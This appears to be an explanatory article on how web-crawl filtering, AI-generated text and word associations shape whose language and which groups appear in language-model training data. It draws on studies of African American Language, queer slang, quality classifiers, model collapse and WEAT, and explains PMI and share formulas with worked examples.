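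The judges also rated 24.5 percent of the C4 texts as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9 percent as inappropriate for a model to produce. These figures are much weaker evidence because the judges agreed little on them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.62 on whether a text seemed native, but only 0.19 on appropriateness and −0.02 on stereotypes.

A corpus can have too little AAL text, or its AAL text can misrepresent how speakers use the language, and solving one problem may not solve the other. Suppose a corpus has 100 texts with AAL features, 49 of which seem native. Adding 100 more from the same sources doubles the amount of text but leaves the share that seems native at 49 percent. Adding 100 transcripts of conversations between AAL speakers instead raises that share to about 75 percent.

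Filters affect whose writing stays in the training data. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters on equal numbers of texts in African American Language (AAL) and White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. They standardized each filter's scores to make them comparable. Thirteen of the 16 filters were more likely to remove the AAL texts. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good writing.

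In a second test, 11 of the 16 filters rated transcripts of AAL conversations higher than lyrics and social media posts. Such filters might keep natural AAL if it were in the data, but few such transcripts are online. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

Deas and colleagues warn that more text in African American Language (AAL) isn't always better for its speakers. Collecting it without their consent could put their privacy at risk, and adding more caricatures of AAL could make models better at producing them. Some speakers may want a model to understand AAL without writing it. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues, which found that African American users preferred chatbots that answered in White Mainstream English.

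### Text written by AI

Language models now write part of the web. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the Open Pangram detector on 10,000 English pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026. One in ten showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited it. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35 percent. But according to the study's methodology, only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a publication date in their code, and those pages aren't a random subset.

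Visokay and colleagues used the same detector and a second one, corrected for both detectors' errors, and estimated that 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained AI-written or AI-edited text. The gap between the two studies is wider when only English pages are compared, with Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 32.8 percent over three times Pew's. They adjust for AI text that the detectors miss and leave out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, while Pew reports the share that its detector flagged, but these differences may not explain the whole gap. The share of pages with AI text is therefore uncertain, but both studies found that it rose steeply.

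AI text is most common on the domains the crawler is least likely to visit. In August 2026 it was on 27.5 percent of pages from the least-linked domains and 11.6 percent of pages from the most-linked. The bottom 99 percent of domains accounted for 78.8 percent of the growth in AI text since December 2021. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a pizza restaurant. People outside large institutions publish on small sites like these, and a growing share of the wording there comes from AI rather than from them. A developer who wanted human writing could favor well-linked domains, but that would strengthen the existing preference for prominent sources.

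AI text could also change who appears on the web, depending on what models write. In *Neutrality Bites*, a conference paper presented in June 2026, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) gave six models a line in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere, such as the river, and asked for up to three sentences to complete it. Across 23,800 completions, the animal was female in 2.2 percent and male in 40.6 percent. In the rest, the model wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. Nield (2026), in *'Virtually Absent'*, reported for ScienceAlert that August that AI had practically erased female characters from children's stories, but the study's prompt didn't mention children.

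In an earlier survey, 1,327 people completed almost the same line, always with the river as the setting, so the fairest comparison uses only the models' river stories.

| River stories | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

The models wrote fewer male animals than people did, and far fewer female ones. Among animals with a gender, 92 percent were male in the models' stories and 75 percent in people's. The people were readers of The Pudding, a data journalism site, so they may not be typical.

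Skewed training text probably doesn't fully explain why female animals are so rare in the models' stories. Nield cites an analysis of 300 popular children's books in which male animals appeared twice as often as female ones. In the models' stories, they appeared about 19 times as often. The share of stories with a male animal also differed between models from the same company, at 40.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 65.2 percent for its successor GPT-5.1. Finkley and colleagues suspect post-training. In an account from the University of Washington (2026), Walsh suggests that companies have lost the female characters by using neutral language to avoid gender bias. This remains a hypothesis because the study tested only finished assistants, not their base models.

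### Does training on model output deepen the skew?

Crawlers can collect AI-written stories and biographies, and developers can train the next model on them. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested this loop on a small scale. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies divided equally among 28 occupations. They then had the model write new biographies, trained on those, and repeated the process for five rounds.

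To measure bias, they asked the model to choose between two occupations for each of a separate set of human-written biographies, for example nurse or physician. The gap is

$$G = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{c}\left(r_{c,\text{men}} - r_{c,\text{women}}\right)^2$$

where $r_{c,\text{men}}$ and $r_{c,\text{women}}$ are the shares of men and women in occupation $c$ whom the model classifies correctly. Squaring keeps gaps that favor men from canceling those that favor women. The experiment had four versions. In two, each round continued training the previous round's model, and in the other two, each round restarted from the same earlier model. The model wrote its biographies either by completing the first 30 tokens of a human one or by imitating three examples.

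| Training | Writing method | Gap before AI text | Highest gap | Gap after round five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | Completion | 13.18 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Continued | Imitation | 13.18 | 18.82 | 13.45 |
| Restarted | Completion | 13.18 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Restarted | Imitation | 13.18 | 19.66 | 18.90 |

The gap grew substantially in three versions. In the other, it rose and then fell almost back to its starting point. The model's accuracy in that version dropped from 80 to 72 percent, so the gap may have narrowed because the model was getting worse at the task.

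Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias increases before a model's general abilities decline. Their results only partly support this. In the first version, the gap increased to 15.84 after one round while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. But the gap grew most in round four, when the MMLU score had already fallen from 42 to 34. Training on the human biographies had also raised the gap, from 10.32 to 13.18, so AI text may not have caused all of the later increase.

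The setup was harsher than ordinary pre-training because the later training text contained no human writing except, in two versions, the openings of biographies. Proskurina and colleagues cite earlier research showing that keeping enough human text can prevent or weaken model collapse, a general decline in quality. The experiment shows that the loop can increase a gender skew, but not by how much in a corpus that is a quarter AI text.

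Rare dialect forms can disappear when models train on text written by other models. Suppose a construction occurs in one of every 10,000 sentences, and a model that reproduces this rate perfectly writes 10,000 sentences. The chance that the construction never appears is $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or about 37 percent, and a new model trained only on those sentences would have no example to learn from. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) points out that such rare forms often make a dialect distinctive. Such chance losses matter most in small dialect collections. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) reports a broader decline in the structural richness of language when five small models trained repeatedly on their own output.

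Speakers of a minority language may switch to another language if AI tools handle theirs badly, and so write less in their own. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), which is about Hakka, presents this as a plausible mechanism, not as proof of decline. It adds that AI assistance could also increase the amount of text in minority languages.

Training on AI-generated text may also reduce the variety of models' output less than post-training does. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews research in which training on synthetic text makes output less diverse, but finds that researchers most consistently identify post-training as the main cause. That would fit the animal stories, where two models from one company differed by 25 percentage points in how often they made the animal male.

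## How filtering changes who is represented

A filter that discarded pages at random would shrink a corpus without changing any group's share of it. Real filters keep some groups' pages more often than others'. If group $g$ has a share $s_g$ of the pages before filtering, and the filter keeps a fraction $r_g$ of them, its share afterwards is

$$s'_g = \frac{s_g\, r_g}{\sum_h s_h\, r_h}$$

where the sum runs over all groups. The denominator is the average rate of keeping, so a group gains share if the filter keeps its pages more often than average and loses share otherwise. Suppose a tenth of pages are about gay people, and a filter keeps 60 percent of those and 90 percent of the rest. The share of pages about gay people falls from 10 percent to about 6.9.

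### Three filters and one page

A lesbian social club in Atlanta might have a 300-word page on its website that explains what a change in same-sex marriage law means for adoption, invites readers to a drag night where the host will "throw shade" at the audience, and ends with a member's story that begins "me and my wife". Nothing on the page would be hostile or sexual.

A word-list filter splits each page into words and deletes the page if any of them is on a list of banned words, regardless of context. The list used for C4 includes "sex", so if the software treats a hyphen as a break between words, it deletes any page that contains "same-sex marriage".

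Developers train a toxicity classifier on comments that people have labeled as toxic or harmless, so that it learns which words and phrases are associated with the toxic label. The classifier gives new text a score between 0 and 1, and developers remove text that scores above a threshold. Words that are common in insults can raise the score even when a community uses them warmly. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 examples of queer slang that annotators had judged harmless. The toxicity classifier used for Dolma marked 7.81 percent of them as toxic, and HateBERT, a hate speech detector, marked 31.16 percent. "Throw shade", drag slang for a sly insult, was among the phrases at risk, so a filter could remove a club's web page for using it in an invitation.

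A quality classifier learns to tell the developers' sample of good text, called the reference set, from a random sample of the crawl, for example by their word counts. Developers then keep the pages that score highest. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that a perfect classifier of this kind would give page $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

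where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ are the probabilities of finding such a page in the reference set and in the crawl. If pages like the club's make up 1 in 100,000 documents in the reference set and 4 in 100,000 in the crawl, the score is 0.2. An encyclopedic page of a type five times as common in the reference set as in the crawl scores 0.83. Whether either page is accurate or useful doesn't enter the formula. The club's page scores low because whoever assembled the reference set included few pages like it.

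### What the word list removed from C4

C4's blocklist began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. In 2021, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* compared C4 with a version built without the list. The list had removed about 8 percent of documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21 percent of tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). Removed documents therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those that remained. This is probably partly because longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word. If each word has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on the list, a 500-word page has a 5 percent chance of removal and a 5,000-word page has a 39 percent chance.

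Only 31 percent of a sample of 100,000 removed documents fell into largely sexual clusters. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics. Among 22 kinds of identity mention, including racial and religious ones, mentions of sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. In a manual check of 50 documents, 22 percent of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 percent of those that mentioned "gay" were not offensive or sexual.

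Most of the pages in that small check were the kind the list was meant to catch. The list reduced how often C4 mentions lesbians, but it may also have made the remaining mentions less pornographic, so it isn't obvious that it left them worse represented in every respect. The loss of harmless pages is still serious, because they included discussions of same-sex marriage and relationships, which a model would need to write about lesbians as something other than a category of pornography.

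The losses were more uneven across dialects. The list removed 42 percent of documents that a classifier labeled as African American Language (AAL) and 32 percent of those labeled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those labeled as white-aligned English. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* recommends against using word lists to filter web text.

### Whose writing a quality classifier prefers

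For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI used a quality classifier whose reference set combined Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description. To find out whose writing it rates highly, they needed many writers with known backgrounds in the same genre, so they used 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers and matched the schools to census data.

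A regression on 968 of the schools estimated how each factor affected the average score, which runs from 0 to 100 percent, with the other factors held constant. Schools in entirely urban counties scored 6.9 points higher than schools in entirely rural ones. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of local adults with college degrees added about 0.6 points, and each doubling of home values added 1 point. A school in an entirely urban county where 60 percent of adults have degrees would therefore score about 11 points higher than one in an entirely rural county where 20 percent do and homes cost a quarter as much. Schools in urban, more educated and wealthier areas thus tended to score higher, but these factors explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

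Topic and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. A short, personal page like the club's would score lower for both reasons.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether the classifier was simply recognizing better writing, and found that its scores didn't track factual accuracy or literary merit. Articles from factually unreliable news outlets scored about as high as articles from reliable ones. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored poorly, lower even than fan fiction.

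High school newspapers are a narrow genre, and all of these schools used the same website template. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers by collecting the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites. They extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations, then ran ten quality and English-language filters on another page from each site. When each classifier removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, a GPT-3-style quality classifier removed 33 percent of home inspectors' pages. When each kept only the highest-scoring tenth, a classifier that used Reddit links as its reference set kept 43 percent of game developers' pages.

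Home inspectors aren't a vulnerable minority, but these results show that a "quality" filter can also select by topic, and so by who writes about it. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations also tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak. Lucy and colleagues expected the filters to favor organizations, which can afford editors, but the filters generally favored individuals. Scores were not significantly related to a country's wealth.

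Location mattered most for the English-language filters. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language, and in others the names of local people, places and products led the filter to misjudge English text. Lucy and colleagues didn't study race or gender, which website owners seldom state.

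### Seven filters on the same text

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied both what developers say about filtering and what filters do. They read 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the methods for removing harmful text into eight types. These include word lists, classifiers, blocked websites, internal safety policies and using only trusted sources such as Wikipedia. They found no filtering method in the reports for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, and found that newer reports tended to describe filtering in less detail than those from a few years earlier.

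They then ran seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents. Software found people's names in the text and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database, to sort them by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The average sample had 85,276 mentions of Western men, 15,272 of post-colonial men, 22,185 of Western women and 5,292 of post-colonial women. The table gives the percentage that each filter removed.

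| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (used for C4) | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list (slurs) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (used for The Pile) | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as reference | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
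| Quality classifier, Reddit-linked pages as reference | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering out harmful text makes vulnerable groups more under-represented and affects women most. Their table largely supports the claim about women for the two word lists and three toxicity classifiers. Western women had the highest removal rate under four of these five filters, and post-colonial women had the highest under HateBase. For Perspective, however, the difference is only between 0.13 and 0.11 percent, or about four mentions of Western women per sample.

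The evidence for the broader claim about vulnerable groups is weaker. For both men and women, the Shutterstock list removed mentions of post-colonial people less often than mentions of Westerners. Only HateBase removed post-colonial mentions more often for both genders.

The quality classifiers removed far more text than the Shutterstock list, and they raised women's share of mentions instead of lowering it. Women made up 21.5 percent of all mentions before filtering. By the share formula, they make up 21.2 percent after the Shutterstock list, 22.1 percent after the Wikipedia-based classifier, and 24.7 percent after the Reddit-based one. Using both the Shutterstock list and the Reddit-based classifier would bring the share to about 24 percent, if the two filters worked independently.

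Filtering can increase a group's share of the text while reducing the amount of text that mentions it. The Reddit-based quality classifier removed about 7,300 mentions of Western women per sample, and the Shutterstock list removed about 930. If the concern is that too little text about women remains for a model to learn much from, the classifier did more harm, even though it reduced mentions of men even more.

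Stranisci and Hardmeier rightly observe that quality classifiers don't reliably remove harmful text, and they give them less weight for that reason. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85 percent of all sentences and 90.5 percent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful (the paper's text gives 93.5 percent). The Reddit-based one kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69.3 percent of the flagged ones. Both therefore raised the proportion of flagged sentences in the corpus. Quality classifiers shouldn't be counted as harm reduction, but developers run them on the same pages as harm filters, and they have a much larger effect on who remains. The conclusion about women is therefore true of harm filters but not of filtering as a whole.

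Some of the text about women that the harm filters removed was probably pornography. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, but it wasn't among the five most common before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that such removals aren't necessarily bad. Their method covers only people with a Wikidata entry, so it can't show what happens to pages about women who don't have one.

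### Audits from 2026

In a follow-up study of people who aren't famous, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl for sentences that mention a gender or a place of origin. They report that the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8 percent of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mention cisgender (not transgender) people. The figures were 61.4 percent for women and 47.3 percent for men.

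These numbers cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so they don't mean that the list deletes three quarters of web sentences about transgender people. They also don't show which group loses more sentences. For example, if a corpus has 1,000 sentences about group A and 1,000 about group B, the filters could flag 100 about A, 77 of them because of the list, and 200 about B, 97 of them because of the list. The list's rate would be 77 percent for A and 48.5 percent for B, even though it removed more sentences about B.

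The list flagged 99.3 percent of sentences mentioning Central Americans, but this result needs particular caution. A region needed only 50 sentences to enter the analysis, so a few similar pages might account for the high rate. Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1 percent of the same sentences.

Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that the filters flagged. One flagged sentence came from a review describing a lesbian character and a drag queen. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the students might have kept a smaller share of a random sample of flagged text.

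Recent quality classifiers use different standards for good writing. DCLM's classifier was trained to favor top-rated answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and synthetic question-and-answer text written to train assistants, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained to reproduce Llama 3's ratings. It scores pages from 0 to 5, and its developers kept those scoring at least 3. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 8.3 percent of FineWeb's tokens from before 2022 met that standard, compared with 9.7 percent of those since.

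Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether FineWeb-Edu's classifier measures educational value or style. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages like Wikipedia articles without changing the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas, and 6 to 7 percent of pages went from failing to passing. The model may have changed some of the content, but the result suggests that the classifier disadvantages writers who explain something well in an informal style.

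Part of the problem came from the ratings used to train the classifier. People rated 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a Llama model did using the same criteria. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

They didn't measure whether the classifier treats social groups differently. The clearest evidence that filters do this concerns dialect. Deas and colleagues found that most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to remove text in African American Language (AAL).

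### The case for filtering

Developers need to filter the raw crawl before training on it because it is full of repeated privacy policies, stray code, spam, pornography and hate speech against many of the groups discussed here. Filtering also makes models better at the tasks developers test. Nait Saada and colleagues used classifiers to select portions of a web corpus, then trained models with 350 million parameters on them. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the classifier kept a smaller fraction of pages. However, when the classifier used mathematical web pages as its reference set, very strict filtering made the results worse.

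They also found that strict filtering often made models worse at predicting the reference set, even as their test scores improved. Their explanation is that the classifier helps mainly by removing pages typical of the noisy crawl, rather than by finding pages like those in the reference set. If so, the benefits don't depend on removing the lesbian club's page. But the classifier has no separate measure of noise, and it gives a low score to anything more common in the crawl than in the reference set, whether spam or a community newsletter.

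The benefits of filtering are also easier to see than the losses. A model can get worse at understanding queer slang or AAL and still do well on school science questions, so a developer who picks filters by scores on those questions would not notice the loss.

### Proposed remedies

Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish, with each word list, how often it flags text about different groups. Developers could do the same for a quality classifier by measuring $r_g$ for each group before using the classifier, but it is difficult to determine which pages belong to which group. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) partly solves this for geography by using web addresses to add region labels to FineWeb. It found some text for every region on every cultural topic it checked, but the amounts varied more than a hundredfold between regions.

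Developers could also filter less strictly. According to *GneissWeb*, lowering FineWeb-Edu's threshold from 3 to 2 leaves 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports using a classifier adapted from DCLM's, with an extremely low threshold so that it would remove only noisy text. For multilingual corpora, *propella-1* (2026) recommends a separate threshold for each language, because one standard can be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others. Looser filtering has a drawback, though, if the pattern that Nait Saada and colleagues found in small models also holds in large ones.

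Filters can also remove less of each page. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) uses a language model to assess individual lines, so that one bad line doesn't cause a whole document to be removed. The Atlanta club's page might lose its invitation to the drag night but keep its explanation of adoption law.

Gururangan and colleagues suggest collecting text from people who are poorly represented. That would help most if developers also added some of this text to the reference set. In the earlier example, increasing pages like the club's from 1 to 4 in 100,000 reference documents would raise their score from 0.2 to 0.5 without changing the classifier's method.

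Developers could also rewrite pages instead of dropping them. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz present the effect of rewriting as a weakness of quality filters because it lets poor pages through, but rewriting could also save good pages that a filter would reject for their style. They note that earlier projects rewrote only pages that had already passed a filter, so the rejected pages did not benefit. Rewriting before filtering would probably save the club's explanation of adoption law, but it would require running a language model over far more text. It would also turn "me and my wife" into an encyclopedia's account of a lesbian couple, so the corpus would still mention lesbians but no longer in their own words.

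## Word associations, default persons and facts left unsaid

A filter can change how many pages mention women without changing which words appear near those mentions. Association bias is the tendency of certain words to appear near mentions of one group more than near mentions of others. It can therefore persist whatever the group's share of the text, and measuring it requires controlling for that share.

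### Separating an association from a shortage

Suppose a corpus has a million sentences. "He" appears in 300,000 of them, "she" in 100,000 and "engineer" in 2,000. Of the sentences with "engineer", 900 also contain "he" and 100 contain "she". "He" is therefore nine times as common as "she" in these sentences, but it is also three times as common in the whole corpus, so part of the imbalance is not specific to "engineer".

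Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words co-occur with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of sentences that contain $x$, and $p(x,y)$ is the share that contain both $x$ and $y$. If pronouns and occupations were independent, 30 percent of the sentences that contain "engineer" would also contain "he", and 10 percent would contain "she".

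| Pronoun | Sentences with "engineer" | Expected if independent | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 900 | 600 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| she | 100 | 200 | 0.5 | −1 |

A PMI of zero means no association, and each additional unit doubles the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence. This ratio is three times as high for "he" as for "she". "He" is also three times as common in the corpus, and multiplying the two factors gives the original nine-to-one ratio.

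If no sentence contains both pronouns, a developer could halve the ratio of "he" to "she" sentences by including every "she" sentence twice. Among sentences that mention an engineer, the ratio would fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1. But an engineer would still appear in only one in a thousand "she" sentences, compared with three in a thousand "he" sentences, so the gap between the two PMI values would stay at about 1.58. Adding text about women reduces an association only if the new text describes them differently.

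PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent, not with labor market data. A corpus that accurately described a mostly male profession would also have a positive PMI between the profession's name and "he", so the score alone can't settle the dispute over whether text mirrors the world.

### Word embeddings and the association test

Two words can have similar associations without ever sharing a sentence. "Kettle" and "teapot" might rarely appear together, but both appear near "tea", "water" and "pour". Word embeddings, the lists of numbers behind the occupation correlations discussed earlier, capture this kind of similarity. Software adjusts the lists, often of 300 numbers per word, until words with similar neighbors have similar numbers. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine:

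$$\cos(\vec a,\vec b) = \frac{\vec a\cdot\vec b}{|\vec a|\,|\vec b|}$$

The cosine between two words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them, is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) reports that, in one set of embeddings, the cosine was 0.767 between "scientist" and "researcher", 0.204 between "scientist" and "smart", and 0.036 between "scientist" and "instead".

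Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used cosines to build the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They modeled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair concepts such as "flower" and "pleasant". WEAT needs two lists of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as science words and arts words, and two lists of attribute words, $A$ and $B$, such as male words and female words. Each target word $w$ gets a score for how much closer it is to $A$ than to $B$:

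$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\vec w,\vec a) - \text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\vec w,\vec b)$$

The effect size compares the average scores of the two target lists and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose "physics" and "chemistry" score 0.10 and 0.06, and "poetry" and "dance" score −0.16 and −0.08. The averages are 0.08 and −0.12, the standard deviation of all four scores is about 0.105, and $d$ is about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. If every score were a tenth as large, $d$ would be the same. A large $d$ therefore means that the two lists' scores barely overlap, even if the gap between them is small.

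Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe embeddings that other researchers had trained on 840 billion tokens of Common Crawl. GloVe counts how often words appear within ten words of each other. The team ran ten tests with word lists from earlier psychological studies, and all ten produced a significant association in the same direction as in people. The table lists six of these tests. In each row, the first group of target words was closer to the first group of attribute words.

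| Targets | Attributes | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant words | 1.50 |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant words | 1.41 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant words | 1.21 |
| Male / female names | Career / family words | 1.81 |
| Science / arts words | Male / female words | 1.24 |
| Mathematics / arts words | Male / female words | 1.06 |

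The racial result doesn't depend on counting slurs, because the lists contain only first names and words such as "freedom", "laughter", "jail" and "filth". Toxic text may still contribute to it, since a general web crawl includes abusive pages and the test can't separate their effect from that of news reports and fiction. Under-representation also limited the test, because some of the African American names from the original study were too rare to use, even in 840 billion tokens.

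Caliskan and colleagues also tested names from a hiring experiment in which employers were 50 percent more likely to offer an interview when an otherwise identical résumé had a European American name rather than an African American one. The European American names were again closer to pleasant words. This fits the idea that employers absorb such associations from language, but it doesn't show that the associations caused their decisions.

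Embeddings also contain accurate information. The gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with women's share of those jobs in the United States in 2015. Like the earlier correlations, this one doesn't show whether embeddings exaggerate or understate the gaps between occupations.

The calculation does not distinguish a harmless association with flowers from a prejudice against a group of people. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), an earlier draft of the study, defines prejudice as bias that is "identifiable only by its negative consequences" and concludes that no algorithm can remove it without knowledge of a society and its ethical problems. That seems right for WEAT at least, since someone has to decide which of the ten associations to worry about.

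WEAT scores are also relative. The science result could arise because science words are close to male words, because arts words are close to female words, or both. Researchers have to examine each gender's associations separately to find out whether one gender has more specific associations.

### The default person

A default person is the kind of person a text means when it names no group. Philosophers and linguists have long argued that the default human is a man and that people treat women as a departure from that default. Bailey and colleagues looked for this default in embeddings trained on the May 2017 Common Crawl, which contained more than 630 billion words from 2.96 billion pages.

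Researchers compared 30 words for people in general, such as "person", "somebody" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 words for women. The average cosine similarity was 0.16 with the words for men and 0.14 with the words for women, so writers use the general words somewhat more like words for men.

The second study replaced the words for people with two lists of personality traits, and the third replaced them with verbs for what people do or what others do to them. Bailey and colleagues repeated all three studies with GloVe embeddings, after preregistering their hypotheses and methods. The *Supplementary online materials* give the results. A positive effect size means the words were closer to words for men.

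| Study | Words compared with gender words | Effect size | Effect size in replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 words for people | 0.465 | 0.67 |
| 2A | 538 common personality traits | 0.286 | 0.26 |
| 2B | 178 traits from research on gender stereotypes | 0.194 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 252 verbs | 0.264 | 0.40 |

These differences, measured in standard deviations, are small to medium. If the cosines followed two bell curves 0.465 standard deviations apart, a randomly chosen cosine for men would exceed a randomly chosen one for women about 63 percent of the time. For an effect of 0.194, it would do so about 55 percent of the time. The replications also used Common Crawl text, so they mainly rule out the result being a quirk of one embedding method.

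The default also affects stereotypes. If "man" can stand for any person, words for men should fit a wide range of traits, while words for women should fit mainly the traits that people consider feminine. Bailey and colleagues found this pattern in study 2A. Words for women were closer to stereotypically feminine traits, such as "compassionate", than to stereotypically masculine ones, such as "brave", with an effect size of 0.344. For words for men, the difference was only 0.056 and not significant. A WEAT on the same data shows a strong association of each gender with its own stereotype, but does not show that most of this association comes from the words for women.

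The replication with verbs gave a less clear result. Words for men were closer to the feminine verbs than to the masculine ones, though the difference was smaller than for words for women. This still contradicts the idea that men have a matching stereotype.

English speakers sometimes use "he" and "man" for people of any gender, which could explain the whole result. Bailey and colleagues removed such words and their female counterparts, and the effect in study 1 barely changed, at 0.43. They also checked whether words for men were more common, and found no significant difference in frequency rank between the two lists. That check is weaker because it gives "laddie" as much weight as "he", so the corpus could still contain much more text about men.

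Topic may also explain part of the effect. The words for people include "citizenry", "masses" and "tribes", which suit writing about politics and war, where men appear more often. Removing any single word made little difference, but that doesn't rule out a topic that many of the words share. Embeddings also can't show whom a writer had in mind. They show that "person" and "man" appear in similar contexts. A male default would produce this similarity, but other causes could too.

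However, the effect doesn't seem to depend on hostile text. Bailey and colleagues found almost the same bias in embeddings trained on biomedical research and clinical notes, where open insults are presumably rare and a toxicity filter would remove little.

### Labeled and unlabeled people

Defaults also affect which people get a label. A writer who assumes that doctors are men may write "doctor" for a man and "woman doctor" for a woman, and linguists call the labeled form marked.

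Labels can make simple counts misleading. Suppose a newspaper archive profiles 600 male doctors and 400 female ones. If writers use "male doctor" for 1 percent of the men and "woman doctor" for 20 percent of the women, they label 6 men and 80 women. Women are then 93 percent of the labeled doctors but 40 percent of all the doctors. The share formula for filters gives the same result if $r_g$ is the rate at which writers label each group, so the labeled share matches the true share only if that rate is the same for every group.

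Pronouns are a better guide in this example, because a profile of a woman will almost certainly use "she", whether or not the writer calls her a "woman doctor". English has no pronouns for race, religion or sexuality, so counts for groups defined by those traits depend much more on when writers choose to mention them. A method that works reasonably well for gender can therefore fail badly for race.

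The phrase "woman doctor" adds one co-occurrence of "woman" and "doctor" to a count, but a reader may infer from the label that doctors are usually men. A corpus full of such phrases could therefore have a high PMI for the pair and still present male doctors as normal.

### Why frequency in text can mislead

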